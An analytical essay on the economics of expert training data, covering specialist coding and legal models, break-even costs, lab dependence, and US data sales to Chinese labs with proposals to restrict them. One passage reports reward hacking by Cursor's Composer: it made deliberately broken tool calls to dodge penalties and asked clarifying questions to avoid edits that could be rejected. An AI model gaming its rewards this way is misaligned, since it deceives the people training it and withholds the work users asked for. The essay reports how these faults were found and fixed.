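Some companies give part of their data away. According to Xira, Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark as open source in May 2026, so competing legal startups can test their models on it. Foody describes this as a familiar sequence, in which a company publishes a test, trains a model to cut its costs, and then trains models for its customers. A published test brings attention and may persuade buyers to judge every product by Harvey's standards, which Harvey evidently values more than keeping the test secret.

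Old archives are harder for competitors to match than new tasks. Thomson Reuters, which trained two models of its own in 2026 starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, also owns Westlaw. Competitors can't order decades of Westlaw headnotes from a supplier, and since the Ross ruling they can't safely copy them. But Westlaw is an archive rather than expert data, and few startups own anything like it.

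### When a better base model arrives

On 8 July 2026 Cognition launched SWE-1.7, a model it had trained for its speciality, coding. Within weeks Moonshot released Kimi K3, a general model that scored 58.2 percent on Cognition's own coding test, the full FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 54.6 percent for SWE-1.7, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*.

Something similar happened with Composer 2.5. It scored 25.6 percent on the main part of FrontierCode, below the 30.1 percent scored by Kimi K2.7 Code, a newer relative of the model Composer was built on. Composer 2.5 still led by 76.0 to 72.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The Terminal-Bench result may be fairer, since one of Cursor's competitors wrote FrontierCode.

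Cognition responded by training again from the new base. SWE-2 gained about 6 points, compared with 12 for SWE-1.7, perhaps because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K3 extensively on coding. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced harder tasks, whose reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0 to 23.9 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 54.6 to 45.5 percent.

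Three general models, Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, also fell below 30 percent on the harder tasks after scoring about 47 percent on the old test. SWE-2's drop therefore doesn't show that it had learned the old test and little else. The harder tasks separated the strongest models from the rest, whether specialist or general.

Cognition recovered quickly with SWE-2.1, a specialist model built on the same Kimi K3 base. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent on the harder test, which covers the kind of work Cognition cared about most. The company had added tasks in fields such as science and cybersecurity and learned to train stably for longer. Moonshot had meanwhile released Kimi K3.1, which scored 19.9 percent on the harder test but beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 by 59.7 to 50.0.

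These cases suggest that a trained model becomes outdated much faster than the tasks used to train it. The best evidence is SWE-2 Flash, which Cognition built on an unrelated base model a tenth the size of SWE-2, adding a stage of training before reinforcement learning. It scored about the same as SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0. A company that keeps its environments and verifiers can reuse them on the next base model, though it has to replace the tasks that model can already solve easily.

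Labs have the same problem with old tasks but more control over the timing. Anthropic knows when its next model will be ready and can order harder tasks in advance. Cognition has to wait for Moonshot or another developer to release a new model, which Cognition's competitors can download the same day.

### A break-even example

Suppose a startup buys 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each and spends $1 million on computing. Its own model then costs $3 million. If it saves $3 per million tokens compared with what the startup was paying a lab, the startup has to serve a trillion tokens to recover the money:

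$3,000,000 ÷ $3 per million tokens = 1,000,000 million tokens

These figures are illustrative, but the computing cost is realistic. Harvey and Fireworks trained Tenet on about 150 B300 chips over two months, according to ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks*. That is roughly 216,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million at an assumed $5 an hour. Thomson Reuters used at most 368 B200 chips over three months, which would cost no more than about $4 million at the same rate. Neither estimate includes salaries, and Thomson Reuters had up to three dozen engineers and scientists on its team.

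Whether a trillion tokens is a lot depends on the company. 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Harvey handles 13 trillion tokens a month. The last row of the table shows the case where a company moves a tenth of that volume to its own model.

| Tokens served per month | Time to recover $3 million | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 20 months | $2.1 million loss |
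| 200 billion | 5 months | $0.6 million gain |
| 1.3 trillion | 23 days | $20.4 million gain |

Suppose a better general model arrives after six months and customers expect its quality. The smallest company has lost $2.1 million and has to start again or give up. The other two have recovered their costs, but they also need a new model. If half of the old tasks are now too easy, replacing them costs $1 million and retraining costs another $1 million. If a new base model arrives every six months, a company has to spend that $2 million each time and needs about 110 billion tokens a month to cover it.

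The lab can also cut its price. Cognition reports that Claude Fable 5 cost $5.84 for an average task on FrontierCode at its medium setting, while Fable 5.1 cost $2.68 and scored slightly higher. Most of that 54 percent cut came from lower charges for text the model had already read. If the lab in the example had charged $5 per million tokens and the startup's own model cost $2 to run, the same percentage cut would reduce the startup's saving from $3 to 30 cents per million tokens, and the startup would need ten trillion tokens to break even. A specialized model can still be cheaper after such a cut. SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode's main tasks at 64 percent lower cost.

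The example overstates the value of expert data, because most of the saving comes from running an open-weight model, which the startup could do without buying any tasks. The $3 million is worth spending only if training turns a model that isn't good enough for customers into one that is. That seems to be the case for Harvey, since Kimi K3 met the criteria of Harvey's lawyers on only about one task in nine.

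### What a company learns from its users

Cursor trains its coding agent on professional judgements that users give for free, such as an engineer's decision to delete the agent's work a minute after receiving it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company gathers billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

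Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. With the new method, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were about 10 percent faster. These improvements are useful but modest, and would not obviously put a company far ahead of its rivals.

The method also created new ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since nobody could reject code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and corrected both faults, but a company with fewer engineers might not have.

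Feedback loses value quickly. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version of a model on reactions to that same version, because reactions to an earlier one are a less reliable guide. A rival that stole last year's feedback would therefore gain little, and so would a company that had kept it but lost its users. The advantage comes from having current customers, as it always has for most software companies.

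User feedback is slower and harder to collect outside coding. A programmer usually finds out within an hour whether an edit works, while a weakness in a contract may not appear until the parties have a dispute years later. Lawyers also have to keep client information confidential. Harvey serves more than 100,000 lawyers, yet the reported list of Tenet's training data doesn't include client files. A legal AI company can have many users and still need to pay attorneys to label examples.

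Labs get similar feedback from their own applications, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. But when customers use Claude through Cursor, Anthropic can see the requests and replies but usually not whether they kept the code. Its contracts with business customers also prevent it from training on their data unless they agree. An application company that has its customers' permission can therefore have records of results that a lab can't easily buy.

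A startup may also know a particular customer's rules, such as a hospital's rule on discharging hip patients. Riley reports that Mercor's co-founder Adarsh Hiremath says models that do well on public tests can still fail on such details, though Mercor has an interest in the claim because it sells tests built around them. Harvey wants to help law firms build their own models. If it does, the firms will own the most distinctive data, and Harvey's protection from competitors will depend on whether the firms find its platform too useful to leave.

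Knowing how other companies' models perform is also valuable. Cognition tests models on more than 100 categories of software engineering and uses the results to choose one for each job, according to its *More Devins in More Places*. One version of Devin has a leading model plan and review the work while a cheaper one carries it out. On FrontierCode, it scored about the same as Fable 5.1 alone and cost $1.43 a task instead of $2.68. Anthropic could build such a system too, but it has less reason to send its customers' work to OpenAI or Moonshot.

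### When the supplier of the model is also a rival

An application company can depend heavily on a lab. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding product, with less than a week's notice. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The OpenAI deal collapsed, and Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf that July. Cognition later reported that its own model, SWE-1.6, had become the most used in the product.

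Anthropic's reason for cutting Windsurf's access was understandable, since it had limited computing capacity and a competitor was about to own Windsurf. But Windsurf had done nothing except find a buyer. Expert data helps against such a cut if the company can use it to train a replacement model, but gives no protection if it exists only as prompts and tests for somebody else's model.

The conflict has since spread to other professions. Anthropic has sold a version of Claude for financial services since 2025. 新智元 reports that Anthropic also released a document-review tool for lawyers and that OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, the founder of the contract-software company Ironclad, to lead its legal business. OpenAI's startup fund was one of Harvey's first investors, but Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra now describes the model companies as future competitors rather than suppliers.

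Having its own model strengthens Harvey's position even if that model handles only some of the work, because Harvey can move tasks to it when a lab raises prices. The labs also have something to lose if they fall out with their customers. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* presents Cognition as a satisfied customer of Claude Fable 5, even though Cognition trains competing models. Both companies evidently gain more from working together than they would from stopping, at least for now.

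A company that starts from an open-weight model still depends on the model's developer, but less than it would with a closed model. Moonshot can't take back weights that Harvey has already downloaded, but its licence still has conditions. Companies that sell access to a model based on Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey's annualised revenue is above $350 million, so it would need an agreement if the rule covers its business. Cursor had a similar arrangement for Composer 2. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

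### Data, computing and new labs

Cursor had what many investors consider the ideal position, with programmers as paying customers, constant feedback and its own model. It still sold itself to SpaceX, which owns the lab that makes Grok. When Cursor first announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said its training was "bottlenecked by compute". The all-stock deal, which closed in August, was worth $60 billion, about 23 times the annualised revenue of $2.6 billion reported in IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). Cursor (2026) listed access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit of the deal.

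The price suggests that customers and their feedback are very valuable to a lab, though the decision to sell suggests that they weren't enough on their own. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that by July the two companies had already released Grok 4.5, the first Grok model they trained together. Cursor was also training a model from scratch, without a Kimi base, using 10 to 20 times as much computing power as its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. A lab may be able to get an application company's records by acquiring the company, even if it can't buy the records separately.

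A leading lab clearly spends more on computing than on expert data, even though the available figures aren't directly comparable. *Feeding the machine* estimated the whole market for expert data at $10 billion in 2025. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at 3.4 times its 2025 rate, and if the whole market had grown as fast, it would have reached about $34 billion a year. It probably grew more slowly, because Mercor took business from competitors. Meta alone forecast at least $115 billion of capital spending for 2026, though much of that pays for buildings and chips that will last for years and also serve its social networks.

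For a small specialist, data can instead be the larger expense, as in the break-even example, where tasks cost twice as much as computing. Such a company avoids most of the computing bill by starting from a model that someone else paid to train, so its main limit is how much good data it can afford.

Off-the-shelf data should help new labs, because they can share the cost of a rubric with other buyers. At the earlier illustrative prices of $1,125 for an exclusive rubric and about a quarter of that for a shared one, a new lab could buy roughly 70,000 shared rubrics for $20 million, while commissioning the same number exclusively would take $80 million. That number is within the range that established labs order for a single training run. Foody says that developers of open models already buy from Mercor, so newcomers aren't limited to what they can collect from the web.

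The largest buyers can still stay ahead. If six labs share Mercor's business equally, each spends about $93 million there in half a year, and they buy from other suppliers too. They get the newest tasks first, because suppliers write those to order for them, and they can test more batches to find out which ones help. A newcomer that buys ready-made tasks gets ones aimed at weaknesses that another developer's model had months ago. Its own weaker model may need exactly those tasks, so shared data probably helps it catch up with last year's leaders much more than with this year's.

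## Sales to Chinese labs and proposals to restrict them

Labs in China also buy expert data from American suppliers. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but according to Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (September 2026), virtually no laws govern the data that suppliers sell there.

### What the reports rest on

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes got the total from two entrepreneurs in the business, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). It linked Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, among others, to the trade. In November an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied among them.

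| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year | Two entrepreneurs repeating estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives |
| Mercor arranged sales with an Alibaba employee | Communications that Forbes described, without identifying what Alibaba bought |
| Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed |
| Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai | A stated belief of the research firm SemiAnalysis |

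The total is therefore the weakest of the widely quoted numbers. It also covers all kinds of data labelling, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments or expert work.

According to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article about the Forbes report, Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's revenue for the first half was $614 million, more than half of it from the second quarter, so 2 percent comes to between $6 million and $12 million for the quarter, or $25 million to $49 million a year.

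If those figures and the total are all correct, Surge, Turing and the smaller suppliers sell Chinese labs roughly $400 million of data a year. That would be a large amount for them, since Surge's entire 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion. Either China matters much more to Surge or Turing than to Mercor, or the total is too high.

Even $500 million is modest compared with what American labs spend. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put each leading lab's spending on data at roughly $1 billion a year. Six Chinese labs sharing $500 million equally would spend about $83 million each.

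AfterQuery and Surge told Forbes that they don't disclose customers, and Mercor declined to comment. None of the three denied the sales, which were legal. Forbes also described a conference in Seoul where Chinese labs approached American sales teams with lists of what they wanted. Tencent's list covered finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. These requests don't show that any sales followed, and ChinaTalk did not establish in its investigation that any supplier had sold environments for cybersecurity or biology, the two fields where it saw a risk of misuse.

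### Did the data improve Chinese models?

SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that access to Surge's environments had played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Both models are now several releases old, but this is still the most specific public claim that American data made a Chinese model better.

Moonshot or Z.ai could test how much the environments bought from Surge help by trial training one copy of a model with them and another without. A third copy, trained on an equal number of tasks the lab built itself, would make the test even more useful, because it would separate the value of buying from Surge from the value of having more tasks. Neither lab has a reason to publish such a test.

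Outsiders could look for weaker evidence, such as invoices and delivery dates, which would show whether the environments arrived in time for the training run. If a model recalled odd details from a private task, it would almost certainly have trained on that task. Neither kind of evidence would show how much the task helped.

Mercor has published a result that makes the claim more plausible. In a September guide, it describes training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate 480-task test rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or about 54 more tasks. A supplier's tasks can evidently improve a strong Chinese model, but Mercor both trained and tested the model, and the guide doesn't mention any purchase by Alibaba.

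A ready-made set may also save a Chinese lab time. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk argues that the grading rules in these sets come from long debates inside American labs about what counts as good work, and that suppliers develop their methods on orders from OpenAI or Anthropic before using them in sets they sell to anyone. This is plausible, since suppliers learn something from every order. It is much harder to say how much of a lab's thinking remains in a standard product, and the newsletter gives no example.

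### The dispute over Mercor

The quarrel became public in early December 2026, when Forbes reported that Ali Ansari, the head of the supplier micro1, had attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. A founder of Scale AI also criticised Mercor, according to the Russian business site RB.RU. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they account for less than 1 percent of revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

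The new figure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 2 percent. Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at about $750 million a quarter by the end of October. If Chinese customers were still paying $6 million to $12 million a quarter, their share would have fallen to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent even if Mercor had dropped none of them. Foody may also have been counting over a different period.

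The share of revenue understates what the Chinese sales are worth to Mercor. A second copy of a finished dataset costs almost nothing to deliver, so if all the Chinese sales were of that kind, 2 percent of revenue could be about 6 percent of gross profit. Mercor has also hired a manager for the region that includes its Chinese customers and, Osawa reports, is planning an Asian office. Both moves suggest that it does not intend to leave the market.

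The critics compete with Mercor for American labs' orders and would gain if those labs came to distrust it. But Scale did walk away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

The seriousness of the critics' accusation depends largely on what they think Mercor sold. Handing over OpenAI's files would be a breach of contract and possibly a crime, but it would be neither to sell Alibaba new programming tasks, even if their writers had learned the work while filling orders for OpenAI. ChinaTalk identified a purchase of software-engineering environments, a description that fits new tasks at least as well as it fits OpenAI's files.

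### China's own supply

Chinese labs have alternatives, but visitors and insiders rate them poorly. Dagher reports that Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in People's Daily that the country's high-quality data is scattered. Lambert says, in a passage quoted by the AI news blog bayesiansapien (2026), that labs often do better to build data and environments themselves, and that their researchers spend meaningful time on this.

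China has domestic suppliers, including UniPat. Some already provide leading labs with environments, though CMLKevin and Sun call these unreliable. Investors have been trying to build Chinese suppliers that could undercut Western prices.

The largest technology companies pay experts directly. Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's platform Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects, writers and other professionals to turn their work into training examples, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Tasks include drafting legal advice, assessing a company's profitability and showing how to divide a job among software agents. A task can take hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan, or about $15 to $74. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially.

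These rates are far below American ones. A Chinese professional who spends three hours on a 500-yuan task earns about $25 an hour, while Mercor has offered $70 to $80 an hour for work on Chinese law. The platforms recruit many people in professions under economic pressure, so they may have plenty of willing applicants.

On 3 June 2026 the National Data Administration, which runs China's data policy, called for industry experts to take a deeper part in annotation, including writing examples for fine-tuning and labelling data for reinforcement learning. This could bring in more people, but recruitment alone won't give them the skill to write rubrics that a model can't exploit.

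### A proposal modelled on chip controls

Dagher, who is studying for degrees in law and philosophy at Yale, sets out the most detailed plan for stopping American sales, in an article for Lawfare. He starts from an analogy with chips. A leading model needs both computing power and training data, American companies lead in both, and Washington restricts only the first. He gives four reasons for treating data as a strategic asset too:

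- Labs spend billions of dollars a year on it.
- Buyers can't easily replace the suppliers. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market.
- Labs pay four to five times as much for data that their rivals can't have.
- American professionals help to design it.

The argument depends mostly on the second reason. Dagher's example is a Mercor evaluation suite for which 256 former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days building simulated firms. If each of them worked the whole time, that is about 1,300 to 2,600 working days. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost $1 million to $2 million. Alibaba could easily afford that, but it may lack people who know how to run such a project and reject bad work. In Epoch AI's interviews, people in the industry named quality control as the main bottleneck, which supports Dagher's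 point.

The higher price of exclusive data is weaker evidence that the data has strategic value, because a supplier that sells to only one lab gives up every other sale and would have to charge several times as much anyway.

The legal plan builds on existing rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In February 2024 President Biden used it to issue Executive Order 14117, which covered bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". The Justice Department then wrote the detailed rules, called the Data Security Program. A broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company can now face civil penalties or prosecution.

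Those rules don't cover a lawyer's rubric, because they exclude data that isn't about an individual, including trade secrets. Dagher would therefore have the president take a further step:

1. A new executive order declares that supplying AI development services to countries of concern is a national emergency.
2. The Justice Department defines the services, from expert reasoning traces to training environments, and lists the Chinese developers that may not buy them.
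3. Suppliers may not sell to any developer on the list.
4. Before selling to anyone else, a supplier must find out who owns the customer and what the data will train. A supplier that ignores obvious warning signs is liable.
5. The department updates both lists as the technology and the companies change.

The rule would apply only to data sold as a service and designed to a customer's specification, a limit Dagher chose to help the rule survive in court. Anyone could still share open-source environments and public datasets.

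That limit leaves a large gap, because suppliers can offer several buyers the standardised datasets Forbes described, which weren't designed to any one customer's specification. A rule written the way Dagher suggests might stop Tencent from ordering 2,000 finance tasks but let it buy 2,000 similar ones that a supplier had already finished.

A year earlier, Hovde had proposed a milder measure, which was for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the chip controls, to monitor data companies, including foreign investment in American ones. Monitoring would not stop any sales, but it could replace the second-hand $500 million estimate with a more reliable one.

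### Making contractors choose

Congress could also use the government's purchasing power to restrict these sales. Surge's customers have included the US Army and Air Force, and in late July Mercor told employees about a new federal contract. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said a government contractor should not also be "helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI" (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

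The Washington Post's *Pentagon says top Chinese internet firms Alibaba, Baidu are aiding military* (2026) covers a Pentagon finding of this kind from June. Taken literally, McCaul's condition would end a contractor's sales to Alibaba but not to a lab that the Pentagon hasn't designated. He has also made the broader demand that the companies stop working for China altogether.

A procurement condition avoids most of the legal difficulties of an export ban, because nobody has a right to a government contract. But it works only on suppliers that want government contracts. AfterQuery would have to weigh at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers against the value of any government work it was offered.

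*New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered a report in October that warned of risks to national security and American technological leadership. The official measures that Dagher mentions in September concerned the use of Chinese models in the United States, not data sales to China. The White House was considering banning businesses from using the models, and Congress was investigating companies that had adopted them.

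Chinese state media responded to McCaul within days. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) stressed that one of the suppliers got only about 2 percent of its quarterly revenue from China. That is a fair point against the claim that the suppliers depend on Chinese money, but even a small sale by Mercor could be important to the lab that bought from it.

The Chinese government seems to consider such data valuable. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting transfers of their own key training data out of China. Roko's Basilisk describes the limits as already decided, but neither account supports more than a consultation.

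### Objections and replies

A Chinese lab can hire an American accountant without Mercor, by finding her online or through a company in Singapore. Roko's Basilisk argues that a rule to prevent this would have to specify which expertise citizens may sell abroad, and that no democracy has ever done so, but the United States has done so for some fields. Since October 2022, for example, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

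Extending that rule to accountants and lawyers would be much more intrusive, and Dagher's proposal targets suppliers instead. A Chinese lab would then have to find, train and check its own experts. That would slow the lab down, though how much would depend on how quickly its managers learn.

Data is also far easier to move than chips. A rubric can be emailed without passing through customs, and a reseller in a third country could buy a dataset and pass it on. Dagher replies that suppliers can practically check who their large customers are because they have only a handful. Whistleblowers who report IEEPA violations can collect 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, which could give the big suppliers' tens of thousands of contractors a reason to report them. He accepts that some data will get through, as smuggled chips do, but argues that raising China's costs is still worthwhile.

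The point about customers is convincing, but the one about contractors is weaker, because experts often don't know which lab they are working for. So the likely whistleblowers are the few hundred employees who manage accounts. A ban on sales also wouldn't prevent theft. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the March breach at Mercor may affect the American advantage in specialised data. A Chinese lab that couldn't buy a rubric might also query American models more heavily instead.

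The legal objection is serious because the Berman Amendment to IEEPA stops presidents from using the law to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. A worked legal answer is text written by a person, so a supplier could also claim First Amendment protection.

Dagher responds by proposing to regulate the service rather than the text. The Treasury's sanctions rules already make a similar distinction, exempting finished works but not works made to order. The Justice Department's rules also deny the exemption to technical or functional data, which would probably include the software in an environment. A rubric is harder to classify because it is both professional writing and part of a system for training models. Finished, off-the-shelf text would be most likely to qualify for the exemption,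 so the courts might protect the kind of data that Chinese labs can most easily buy today.

Opponents of chip controls have long warned that a ban would give Chinese producers a captive market, and this argument applies at least as well to data. If American companies left, local suppliers and companies in other countries could compete for up to $500 million a year. The local suppliers would need experts and software rather than a chip factory. The Information has reported that Appen, based in Australia, increasingly serves Chinese model builders. Dagher replies that China would have to use scarce labour and computing power to replace what it now buys. Both arguments could be right if a ban hurt Chinese labs for a year or two and then helped Chinese suppliers. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the harm to the labs would last.

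Most American suppliers could probably bear the lost income, though AfterQuery might suffer more. The loss would be about 5 percent of the roughly $10 billion customers spent on expert data in 2025, and probably a smaller share now.

Sean Cai, a data consultant, raised a less obvious cost with Forbes. He expects restrictions to damage American open-source work, because only two or three labs are rich enough to build expert networks of their own. Shared datasets help to explain why. Suppose one costs $900,000 to make and six labs buy it at $150,000 each. If three of the six are Chinese and a ban removes them, the other three have to pay $300,000 each, and a small American developer may drop out. (The numbers are illustrative.)

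Dagher's article does not answer this, and it leaves out the American companies that build on Chinese models. Cursor, Cognition and Harvey all started from versions of Kimi, so if American environments improved Kimi, some of the benefit returned to the United States because these companies could download a better base model.
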